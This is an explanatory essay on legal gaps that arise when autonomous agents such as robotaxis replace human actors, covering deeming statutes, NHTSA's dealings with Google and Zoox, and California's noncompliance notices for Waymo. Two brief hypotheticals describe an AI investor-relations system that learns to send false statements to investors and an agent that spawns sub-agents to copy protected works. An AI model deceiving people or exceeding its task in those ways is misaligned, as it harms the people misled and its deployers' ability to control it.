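# How deployers of autonomous agents can exploit laws written for human actors

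## What does it mean for a law to presuppose a human actor?

Most rules about conduct date from a time when only people could act. Traffic codes consist of orders to drivers, fraud statutes cover people who knowingly lie, and a contract needs two parties who agree. Software now drives taxis, trades shares, answers customers and places orders, often without a human approving each act. Such software is called an autonomous agent, and its deployer is the person or company that puts it to work and profits from it, whether or not they also built it. When an agent replaces a human, a rule can be left with nobody to apply to, and the deployer may then run the same business without a burden that competitors with human staff still bear.

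Lawmakers have faced versions of this problem before. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts with Roman slaves, who did business although they were not persons in law. A creditor could sue the master for the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal, and otherwise up to the value of the fund that the slave managed. The same problem arose with corporations, and in 1909 the US Supreme Court rejected the doctrine that a corporation could not commit a crime. Each solution is an attribution rule, which treats one actor's act as the act of a named legal person. A legal person is anyone, whether a human being or a company, who can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. No AI system is a legal person today, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes to keep it that way.

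### One rule and its four assumptions

A human-actor presumption is an assumption in a rule, stated or unstated, that a human being fills some role. For example, under *Section 21453* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), "a driver facing a steady circular red signal alone shall stop". This rule and the ones around it contain four such presumptions.

A command must be addressed to someone. *Section 305* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) defines a driver as "a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle". If a car with an empty front seat runs a red light, nobody has broken the rule until the law identifies someone as the driver, and the American states that have addressed this question have answered it inconsistently. In *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles*, the University of Baltimore law professors Hubbard and Starger counted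 more than 40,000 state laws that are unclear or ineffective for automated vehicles. They attribute the problem to the assumption that "flesh-and-blood humans" drive, and estimate that new definitions of "driver" and "operator" would fix more than 80% of these laws. They did not count cases in which an operator escaped legal consequences.

Some traffic rules also presuppose a state of mind. Section 21453 doesn't mention intention, so on its face a driver who failed to notice the light has broken the law just as much as one who took a chance on it. Intention matters in related rules. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2241. Driver and Driving Defined* (2025), a person drives a vehicle when he or she "intentionally causes it to move". The California Legislature (2021) summarised reckless driving as requiring "willful or wanton disregard" for safety.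 If the driver hits someone, a civil court will compare the driving with what a reasonable person would have done.

The rule also presupposes a driver who understands, because the driver must wait for a signal to proceed and recognise it when it appears. The same California bill proposed to remove a defence for cyclists who go through a red light because they wrongly believe it is the kind that responds to waiting traffic. That defence makes sense only for a rider who has beliefs. Contract law depends on understanding much more than traffic law does, since a contract rests on assent, though legislatures have already loosened that requirement. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote a Connecticut statute under which two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did.

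Finally, a penalty needs someone who can bear it. A human driver can pay a fine, lose a licence or go to jail, but a company can only pay the fine. Enforcement also assumes a human driver: *Section 100-680* of the California Vehicle Code (2009) describes a red-light camera as a device for photographing the licence plate "and the driver". Rules on who may drive make the same assumption. Maryland sets age and medical requirements for school bus drivers, an example that The Regulatory Review's *State Laws Neglect the Needs of Automated Vehicles* (2024) takes from Hubbard and Starger's work on that state. Software has no age or health, so these requirements neither qualify nor disqualify it.

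### How the law reaches people who act through others

Suppose a taxi company's employee runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the driver and, more usefully, the company. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on how English private law treats harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts, but they will probably consult it. According to *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concluded that an employer would not be vicariously liable if software took the driver's place. One party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and software is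 not a person and commits no wrong of its own. An employer is still liable in the usual way for an employee who uses AI carelessly. American agency law also refers to persons. The standard definition quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) requires one "person" to manifest assent to another "person", who agrees to act on the first one's behalf.

Replacing the driver with software therefore makes the cyclist's claim harder, even if every other rule stays the same. Proving the driver's carelessness was enough to hold the company liable, but now the cyclist must show that the company itself was at fault or find another basis for liability. The Taskforce accepts one such basis, the non-delegable duty, which a party cannot shed by handing the job to someone else. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment, and either is likely to be liable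 for harm from AI even if using the AI was not negligent. A taxi company would not normally owe a passing cyclist such a duty.

Crimes and frauds are harder, because a company has no mind of its own. Courts therefore attribute to the company the state of mind of some human within it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, tests this method on an invented case in *AI and the Law* (2025). A company lets an AI system handle all its communication with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products persuade more people to sign, and it sends them. No employee reads the messages. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is an offence under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. Knowledge is hard to show, since nobody at the company knew of any particular statement. Recklessness requires that the company was aware of the risk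 and took it unreasonably, and good testing records would help the company to deny that. If neither can be shown, there is no offence, although a salesman who knowingly told investors the same lies would be convicted.

Negligence requires neither a guilty mind nor an employee, so it seems well suited to machine accidents. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable harm. The Law Commission finds foreseeability less of an obstacle than it seems, because a very unlikely harm can still be foreseeable, and its exact mechanism need not have been. If a thoroughly tested domestic robot injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the injury probably still counts as foreseeable, because the robot shared a home with the child. The claim is more likely to fail on breach, since makers who took every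 reasonable precaution did nothing wrong. A claimant who cannot learn why the system acted as it did may also be unable to show that better conduct by the defendant would have prevented the harm. Several companies may have trained, adapted, sold and operated the system, and it is not yet clear which of them owes a duty to the person harmed.

Strict liability does not require fault. Its main form here is product liability, under which the producer of a defective product pays for the injury even if it was careful. European countries adopted it from the 1980s, partly to put the cost on those in the supply chain who could best reduce the harm and insure against it. Since nobody's state of mind matters, the rule works even without a human actor, but it is limited to products. The law firm Freshfields reports in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the Taskforce reads the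 British regime as applying principally where AI forms part of a physical product. That covers a driverless taxi but most likely not a chatbot. The claim is also against the producer, or in some cases the importer or supplier, so it does not reach a company that merely buys and operates the taxis. Where no strict rule applies and nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means on the victim.

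### Does autonomy break the link to a responsible person?

Lawyers disagree about whether these strains leave a serious gap in the law. The Taskforce thinks they mostly do not. It says a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, summarises the position as meaning that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A court would judge the human decisions made before the harmful act, such as how to test the system and how closely to watch it. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce still concedes that "liability gaps" may emerge over proof of causation.

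Ayres and Balkin make a related argument about what the law should do. They acknowledge that a rule that depends on intention "might immunize the use of AI programs". They propose presuming that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts, or holding the people behind it to a standard of reasonable care, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human with a machine. They also argue that the law requires actual intention largely to protect human liberty, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit does not silence speakers, and that a program has no liberty to protect. This is persuasive for damages but less so for criminal law, where the one who goes to prison is a human who may have intended nothing.

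Mukherjee and Chang take the opposite view of the law as it stands. They build on the philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that learning machines open a "responsibility gap" because their makers cannot, even in principle, predict what they will do. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected works on a large scale. Direct copyright infringement requires a volitional act of copying, and the user only asked for a report. Contributory infringement requires knowledge or wilful blindness, and vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise. The developer can plead that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Autonomy, they argue, "becomes a shield" for both the user and the developer. The example is hypothetical, though, and each step is an argument a defendant could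 make, not a court ruling. A judge might well find that a user who can switch the agent off has the ability to supervise it.

The two camps are largely talking about different rules. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* covers only non-deliberate harms in private law, where the usual question is whether somebody was careless. The copyright example and the lying investor-relations system both depend on what some human knew or willed about a particular act. Greater autonomy raises the level of care a court can expect of a deployer, but also makes it less likely that any human knew of the act. Both sides can therefore be right, and gaps are most likely in rules that require knowledge, intent or a human body.

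Gervais and Nay (2026) take a middle position in *The Phantom Agent*. They separate whether an AI system is a legal person from who is responsible for its conduct. They would answer no to the first question, and they think rules modelled on agency law can settle the second. An older article, *Machines Without Principals*, treats existing machines as instruments of the people and companies behind them, but allows that fully autonomous ones "may be quite different".

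### Gaps, windfalls and exploitation

A rule has a gap when lawmakers meant it to cover a case, but the case escapes it because no human fills the role the rule requires. Uncompensated harm alone does not prove a gap because, as the Law Commission points out, people and companies also cause harm for which nobody is liable. A workable test is whether somebody would have had to answer for an employee who did the same thing. If so, and nobody has to answer for the software, the rule has a gap. *Law-Following AI* (2025) addresses such cases when it describes agents increasingly capable of acts "that would be illegal if performed by humans".

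Suppose a city can fine only human drivers for running red lights. If a driverless taxi runs one, nobody can be fined, which is a gap in the law. The taxi company benefits incidentally when it avoids a fine this way, perhaps without noticing. A deployer exploits the gap by deliberately using it, whether by citing it as a defense, arranging operations around it or working to keep it in the law. The taxi company would be exploiting the gap if it contested a ticket on the ground that the car had no driver, or lobbied against a bill that would close the gap.

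Accusations of exploitation are easy to make and hard to prove, so it helps to rank the evidence from weakest to strongest:

1. Scholars or officials argue that a deployer could use the gap.
2. A deployer benefited from it.
3. A deployer pleaded it, in court or before a regulator.
4. A deployer arranged its business around the gap, or lobbied to create or keep it.
5. Documents show that escaping the rule was the purpose.

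Exploitation in the strict sense begins at the third rung, but evidence there only weakly supports an inference about motive, because defence lawyers use whatever arguments are available. Conduct on the fourth rung is stronger evidence but can have innocent explanations. A company may remove the human from its cars to save wages, and may lobby for new definitions because it wants certainty. Only the fifth rung settles motive, and internal documents seldom come to light without a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak, so their absence is weak evidence of innocence. The cleaning robot, the lying investor-relations system and the copying agents are invented cases, so they belong on the first rung.

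## Who is the driver when no human is driving?

Hubbard and Starger extrapolated their count of more than 40,000 problematic state laws from Maryland alone. The University of Baltimore's *Law School Partners with State to Investigate Updates to Maryland Laws* reports that the university's law school and Maryland's highway agency launched an audit of every Maryland statute and regulation relevant to automated driving, with a team of four professors and six students. *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles* acknowledges that the agency paid for part of the research. The Regulatory Review reports that Hubbard and Starger examined 70,000 Maryland laws and found 303 that needed reform, then found 539 more when they looked at how the laws use the words "driver" and "operator". They considered Maryland typical of the country, so they multiplied the total of 842 by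 50 states to get "at least 42,100".

The national number is therefore one state's result scaled up. It is a fair guide to the size of the problem, but between a third and a half of the states had already adopted some reform, so their totals may be lower. Courts can also enforce an unclear law. A judge who has to decide whether a driverless car must keep to the right will probably say yes, whatever the definition of "driver". A deployer could dispute how the 42,100 laws apply, but that is very weak evidence that anyone has exploited them.

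Maryland's Transportation Code defines a driver as "any individual who drives a vehicle" and gives "operator" the same meaning (Hubbard, 2026, *Testimony Regarding House Bill 1295*). More than 680 of the 842 doubtful laws, just over 80%, rely on one of these words, and new definitions would fix them.

About 160 Maryland laws remain, or roughly 8,000 nationwide by the same multiplication. A new definition doesn't help with these, because someone first has to decide what the rule should require. For example, Maryland's school bus drivers must wear seat belts, and calling the software a driver doesn't settle whether the belt must be fastened when the driver's seat is empty. Laws on alcohol, children and education raise larger policy questions. A legislature might have to decide whether a drunk passenger alone in a robotaxi commits an offence, or who must check that a child is strapped in when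 no adult is aboard.

### Whom legislatures have named

A deeming statute defines who counts as the driver or operator of a vehicle that no human is driving. Different American legislatures have chosen the owner, the company that vouched for the vehicle, the person who switched the system on, or the software.

A 2017 Texas statute treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when assessing compliance with traffic law, even if the owner is not in the vehicle. This gives police a legal person to cite. In Arizona, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, the company that certifies to the state that a vehicle can obey traffic law may receive the citation if the vehicle breaks it. Hubbard recommended that Maryland adopt the same rule.

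California and Georgia treat whoever set a driverless car going as its operator. Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". This is easy to apply when someone presses a button in their own car, but harder for a robotaxi, where a passenger starts the ride, dispatch software sends the car and a company runs both the software and the car. Even with this definition, Californian police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation until a reform took effect in July 2026.

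Tennessee treats the software as the driver. Under the statute reproduced in Pocket Law's *Liability for Accidents Involving an Ads-Operated Vehicle*, a fully engaged automated driving system "shall be considered the driver or operator" if it is operated reasonably and according to the manufacturer's instructions. One purpose of this rule is to determine the liability of the vehicle's owner or lessee for injury and death. It protects the owner, who can respond that the software was driving. The victim's claim then depends on product liability and other existing law, which the statute does not change. In 2019, Florida also made the software the operator, replacing an earlier rule that the operator was the person who engaged the technology.

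Another approach is to have a company volunteer in advance to take responsibility for automated vehicles. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states to adopt, takes this approach in its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). The act centers on the "automated driving provider", defined as a person that makes a declaration to the state agency and then designates the vehicles it answers for. A similar earlier draft, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's *Model State Automated Driving Law* (2017), makes the provider liable for traffic violations.

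Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also puts a company in the driver's place. Temple University's *Rules of the Road* describes it as shielding drivers and placing responsibility on companies when an automated vehicle goes wrong, with full effect by 2027. The Act does this without calling the software a driver. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through the system's driving but keeps duties such as insuring the vehicle. If the vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act settles some of the questions that merely redefining "driver" would leave open, because it divides the old driver's duties between the human and the company.

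German law keeps a human in the driver's role for longer. Since 2017, the Road Traffic Act has treated a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car as the driver, even when that person is not steering. A 2021 amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved areas but requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate them remotely. A vehicle's keeper is also liable for injuries it causes, without proof of fault. A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi in Germany can therefore sue the keeper without first establishing who the driver was.

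By July 2026, 28 American states allowed some form of deployment of automated vehicles, 8 allowed only testing and 14 had no specific law, based on a count from the table in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. Some of the 28 allow only narrow deployment. Louisiana, for example, admits only commercial vehicles. Most of the 28 require no licensed driver for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 of the industry's automation scale. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task under set conditions and never relies on a human to take over (Minond, *Liability Issues with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023).

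A state can also take a licence away. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, pointed out in 2018 that states could either license the entity in control of the system or waive the licence requirement. Every state that had acted had waived it, "potentially creating a dangerous loophole". Texas has since narrowed the loophole. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run vehicles commercially with no human driver. The department can suspend or revoke that authorisation, so the company now risks more than a fine.

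### A driver that nobody can sue

House Bill 1295, introduced in Maryland in 2026, would make the automated driving system the operator of a driverless car. Hubbard supported the bill but objected to this clause. The system is "not a legal person", so a pedestrian cannot sue it and an officer cannot give it a ticket. Hubbard compared the clause to declaring that a steering wheel is the driver. The bill's other sanctions are slower than a ticket. If state officials had information that a vehicle might be dangerous, they could ask the company about it, but they would have to allow a reasonable time for a reply and might have to hold a hearing before withdrawing permission. The bill would also stop local governments from adding their own requirements.

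William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, propose a legal fiction called the "computer driver" in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). A court would ask whether the computer drove at least as carefully as an attentive and unimpaired human would have in the same situation. If it did not, it was negligent, and its manufacturer would pay. They want the fiction partly because American states regulate drivers while the federal government regulates equipment, so treating the computer as equipment could shift decisions about liability from the states to the federal government. But the fiction is useful only because it comes with a duty of care and a party who pays. If a legislature calls the computer the driver without adding these, the defendant is a machine that has no money and is not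 a legal person.

Supporters of these statutes reply that ordinary law covers what the statutes leave out. *R Street Testimony in support of MD HB 1295*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praises the bill for defining accountability and setting minimum insurance. A victim can sue the manufacturer over a defective product, and an insurer covers the vehicle. This reply is strongest for companies that build, own and run robotaxis, since almost any definition of the driver points to the same firm. It is weaker when one company's software drives another company's car.

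Product liability also requires a different kind of proof. The victim of a human driver can show that the driver ran a red light, but the victim of a defective product must usually show what was wrong with the product, which may mean paying experts to examine software that the manufacturer controls. The expense may be worthwhile after a death but hardly after a dented door. Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), links to a video on why using product liability for computer drivers "is likely to break the court system". The Maryland Association for Justice's *Vehicle Laws* (2026), from the state's trial lawyers, proposed that if the system broke a traffic law and harmed someone, the violation would itself count as negligence. Trial lawyers gain from rules that make claims easier, but the proposal does address the problem of proof. It would still need a legal person to be negligent.

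Insurance has a similar limit. IIHS lists required coverage of at least $5 million in California and Nevada, while Texas and Arizona require only the same coverage as for ordinary cars. The Maryland bill would set $1 million. But a liability policy generally pays only when the insured party is liable, so if a statute lets the owner say that the software was driving, the owner's insurer may say so too. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this problem by making the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensate the victim directly. The insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault.

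Neither reply addresses criminal law. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Widen and Koopman consider a car that runs a red light and kills someone while its human occupant is legally free to read a book. They ask whether the manufacturer is criminally liable if the occupant is not. They say the industry repeatedly asserts, mainly with civil claims in mind, that existing law is sufficient, and they treat the unanswered criminal question as evidence that it is not.

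### Who asked for this wording

In a letter to Maryland legislators, Tabuteau (2026), writing for Volvo Group North America, which is developing driverless freight trucks, asked for "legal clarity", including recognition of the automated driving system "as the legal operator when engaged". Under the text attached to the letter, any vehicle law that "by its nature applies only to a human driver" would not apply to the operator of a driverless taxi. This exemption would cover many of the laws that cannot be fixed by redefining who the operator is. The text would also bar higher insurance requirements imposed solely because a vehicle drives itself.

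Hubbard criticised the operator clause in testimony dated two days before Volvo's letter, so Volvo may not have invented it. According to the Maryland General Assembly, the Senate version, SB 909, would likewise treat the system as the operator and as "licensed to operate the vehicle". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also supported the legislation. In *Testimony before the Maryland House of Delegates Environment & Transportation Committee*, Perez (2026) told legislators on Waymo's behalf that Maryland would join more than twenty-five states with a clear framework for commercial use.

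The companies lobbied for wording that would, on Hubbard's reading, weaken enforcement, but that is poor evidence that they aimed to escape it. A company that wants to run trucks without drivers needs a law that permits it, and naming the system as operator is the simplest way to write one. Hubbard's amendment would have given the companies the same permission but also made them receive the tickets, so their response to it would be better evidence of their aim than their support for the bill. The legislation evidently stalled. Supporters were still promising to get it "across the finish line" when The Banner (2026) reported on it, and in July Maryland still allowed only testing with a licensed driver in the vehicle.

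### Vehicle standards written for hands and feet

Federal law regulates how vehicles are built, and in this area the human-actor presumption has mostly worked against deployers. A traffic rule addressed to a driver may bind nobody if the car has no driver, but a rule that every car must have a brake pedal still applies, so leaving the pedal out makes the car illegal. Under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles in advance, but it tests some of them afterwards and conducts investigations.

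In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how these standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting directly behind the steering controls. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless for Google's car and the rules that use it as inapplicable, interpret it as the software, or interpret references to the driver's position as the left front seat. The first option would have exempted the car from every rule that uses the word. In February 2016, NHTSA (2016) chose the software as its starting point. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

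NHTSA's letter gave Google much less than Fortune (2016) suggested when it carried a Reuters report calling this a major step towards approval of autonomous vehicles. One standard requires that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", and NHTSA held that no reading of "driver" could overcome those words, since the software has "neither feet nor hands". For the same reason, the car could not meet a requirement that the driver be able to work the headlamp switch by hand or foot. Where a standard required only that controls be operable by the driver, the software could count as the driver, but NHTSA had no test for whether something was "visible to" a computer and so could not conclude that the car complied. NHTSA told Google to seek exemptions while the agency considered new rules. The letter interpreted vehicle standards on the facts Google had described, so it did not make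 software a driver under state traffic law or make any company liable for a crash.

Instead of waiting for new rules, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, announced in July 2022 that it had certified a vehicle without traditional driving controls as compliant with every applicable standard. NHTSA demanded information in September 2022, opened a formal inquiry in March 2023 and inspected two vehicles. In December 2024 it sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the inquiry, calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its own vehicles when an exemption was available.

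In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), a letter to NHTSA's chief counsel, Zoox maintained that it had acted in good faith on a "reasonable and logical reading" of standards written for human drivers. NHTSA considered hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors mandatory even in a car that no human would ever drive. Zoox replied that the agency had previously accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were unnecessary, which made the remaining requirements ambiguous. It asked for an exemption anyway, on the understanding that its cars would stay on the road in the meantime.

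NHTSA extended its exemption programme for automated vehicles to American-built ones only in April 2025. In August it gave Zoox the first such exemption and closed the inquiry. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its cars met the federal standards. It also had to correct its statement to California that the robotaxi was certified to all of them, and Zoox (2025) sent the state's regulator an updated request that reflected the change. NHTSA's closing summary covers 64 vehicles and mentions no fine.

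Zoox received more than a windfall, because it designed and certified a vehicle on the reading that there was no human driver, and argued that reading to a regulator. For about three years, it avoided the conditions that come with an exemption. Yet it announced the certification publicly, and NHTSA itself had interpreted "driver" as software in 2016. A brake pedal also has no purpose when nobody aboard is meant to brake, so it is hard to say that Zoox escaped a burden the rule was meant to impose. It did avoid the process for deciding whether the car was safe enough without a brake pedal.

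Zoox has since gone through that process. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), it applied in August 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, covering up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period for two years. NHTSA granted the application in July 2026, finding that full compliance would keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption runs until July 31, 2028, and NHTSA controls where and how the cars operate through authorisations that it can expand as the technology matures. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) describes it as the first approval of its kind. Zoox still needs permission from states and cities, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

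NHTSA is meanwhile rewriting the standards. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, lists a 2022 rule that updated 13 crash-protection standards and defined "manually operated driving controls". In 2026 the agency proposed exceptions for vehicles without such controls in the standards on gear selection, windscreens and tyre labels, and in June it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. In 2016 it had told Google that only a new rule could remove that requirement.

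## What did robotaxi operators gain when police could not write them tickets?

Robotaxis carried passengers in California for years before police could penalise one for a moving violation, an offence in how a car is driven, such as running a red light. In 2023 NBC Bay Area obtained an internal memo in which San Francisco's police chief, Bill Scott, told officers that "no citation for a moving violation can be issued" to a car in driverless mode. California law already counted whoever set a driverless car going as its operator, but a company has no driving licence. Police must issue a moving violation ticket to a licensed person, and it goes on that person's driving record, as a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

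The memo gave one police department's reading of the law. In April 2024 the California Assembly Transportation Committee, in *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), still said it was unclear whether San Francisco's police could cite a driverless car and whom they would cite. An officer could have ticketed the company and let a judge decide whether the ticket was valid.

The gap drew wide attention in September 2025, when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. Officers pulled it over but issued no ticket because there was no driver to cite, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025). They told Waymo about the turn and hoped the company would reprogram the car. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, said that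 regulators already oversaw the company closely and that its system "is designed to respect the rules of the road".

Waymo benefited from the gap, which puts San Bruno on the second rung of the ladder of evidence. The company did not argue that its car had no driver, because nobody charged it. When NBC Bay Area raised the subject in 2023, Chris Ludwick, a product management director at Waymo, said the company did everything it could to ensure good driving whether or not police had jurisdiction, and he did not defend the immunity.

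Fines would have meant little to Waymo, which Alphabet owns. But a human driver also collects points for each violation, and enough points lead to a suspended licence. Waymo's cars built up no such record. The Assembly committee noted that, to get a permit, a company certifies that its cars can obey every traffic rule, so a citable offence would in theory prove a breach of the permit. Without tickets, nobody made that finding. The state also knew little about how the cars behaved, because companies with a full deployment permit did not have to report collisions to the DMV. San Francisco learned of many incidents only through emergency calls.

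### How a ticket became a notice

In January 2024, State Assembly member Phil Ting set out to close the gap. The first version of his bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), only stated an intent that each offending car receive fines and points "in the same manner as a human driver", with the permit holder paying. By April, Ting had turned this into a rule that police would cite the manufacturer whenever the autonomous technology was engaged, even with a person in the driver's seat. Here "manufacturer" means the company that makes the autonomous technology, so Waymo and not Jaguar, which builds many of Waymo's cars. The manufacturer could contest the citation, but after a conviction it would have 60 days to fix the error that caused the violation.

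The committee could not tell how points would apply to a company under this version of the bill, and it found that the bill set no consequence for missing the 60-day deadline.

At a State Senate hearing in June 2024, industry representatives opposed AB 1777 along with other autonomous vehicle bills. They argued that the bills would burden manufacturers and the DMV, cut short the DMV's own rule-making and intrude on federal authority. Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update*, which is openly hostile to the industry, reports these arguments but no objection specifically to tickets. AB 1777 also required emergency phone lines, two-way voice links and other equipment, which would have cost the companies more than traffic fines.

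The most important objection seems to have come from the courts. On August 2 the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, wrote to oppose the bill. Its director of governmental affairs, Jasperson (2024), called the traffic court plan "not operationally viable" because the penalties were designed for individuals. If a person ignores a ticket, the state can suspend their licence or garnish their wages, and neither method clearly works on a company. The courts expected to be left with unpaid fines while the faulty cars kept driving. The council asked for an administrative process at the DMV instead, and said it had already discussed one with Ting's office, the California Highway Patrol and the DMV.

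On August 23, about a week before the legislative session ended, Ting replaced the citation with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Five days later the council withdrew its opposition. Ting told Mission Local that he made the change after consulting the council and the Highway Patrol. "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies," he said, arguing that billion-dollar companies would treat tickets as a cost of doing business and would not fear license points as drivers do.

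Critics thought the amended bill favoured the industry. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, which represents professional drivers, complained that human drivers would also like "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, blamed the industry's "outsize power" in the state capital. He still considered the bill a step forward because the state would finally collect data that the companies kept secret.

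The dates support Ting's account. The council sent its letter three weeks before the amendment, which did what the council had asked. But the council objected to traffic court, not to fines. The DMV could have imposed a civil penalty through its own process, much as Californian cities collect parking fines from companies without involving a traffic court. The council's objection therefore explains why the matter moved to the DMV, while Ting's own doubts about fines explain why the penalty disappeared.

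The companies did lobby against a bill that would have closed the gap, which is conduct on the fourth rung, but it is weak evidence for that rung because they opposed so much else in the same package. According to the April analysis, Ting's office was also working on the bill with manufacturers, but there is no public evidence that any company asked for the fines to be removed.

### What happens after a notice

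Police have been able to issue the notices since July 1, 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration papers or hand it to a company employee who arrives at the scene. Without a traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

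The DMV reviews the incident and decides what the company must fix. It can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering. If the company can't correct the problem or keeps breaking the rules, the DMV may act against its permit. There is no fine at any stage, although the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says the process lets police "cite" companies.

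The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) identifies a serious weakness. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice they give a company, and it is unclear how they could check that the company had passed it on. Hiding a notice would usually be foolish, because the company would risk its permit to avoid a review that carries no set penalty, but the DMV's records still depend on the companies' honesty.

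The number of notices issued so far does not appear to be public. The DMV planned to require companies to report the notices, so a count may be published later. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether police use the notices or whether the DMV acts on them.

The same law deals with another rule that assumes a human driver, the duty to obey firefighters and police who direct traffic by gesture and voice. An empty car may not respond. San Francisco's fire chief told the June 2024 hearing that crews had called the companies and reached voicemail. Since July 2026, a company must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, through someone who can see the vehicle's situation. Officials can also electronically declare an area closed, and the company must then direct its cars out within two minutes.

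The need for these rules was clear by then. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. On July 4, 2026, just after the new rules took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). Later that month, a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

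### Fines that do reach the owner

Parking law has no such gap, because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle and its owner pays. Parking tickets therefore give some idea of what moving violations might have cost Waymo if police could have ticketed them.

From January 2025 to mid-July 2026, Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco, with fines of $957,008, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). That is about $115 per ticket, compared with $110 in 2024, when the company received 589. Part of the increase in tickets reflects a larger fleet, which grew from more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

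| | 2025 | 2026, at the pace up to July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets per year | 4,178 | about 7,500 |
| Cars in the Bay Area | 800 | 1,200 |
| Tickets per car per year | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Fines per car per year | about $600 | about $720 |

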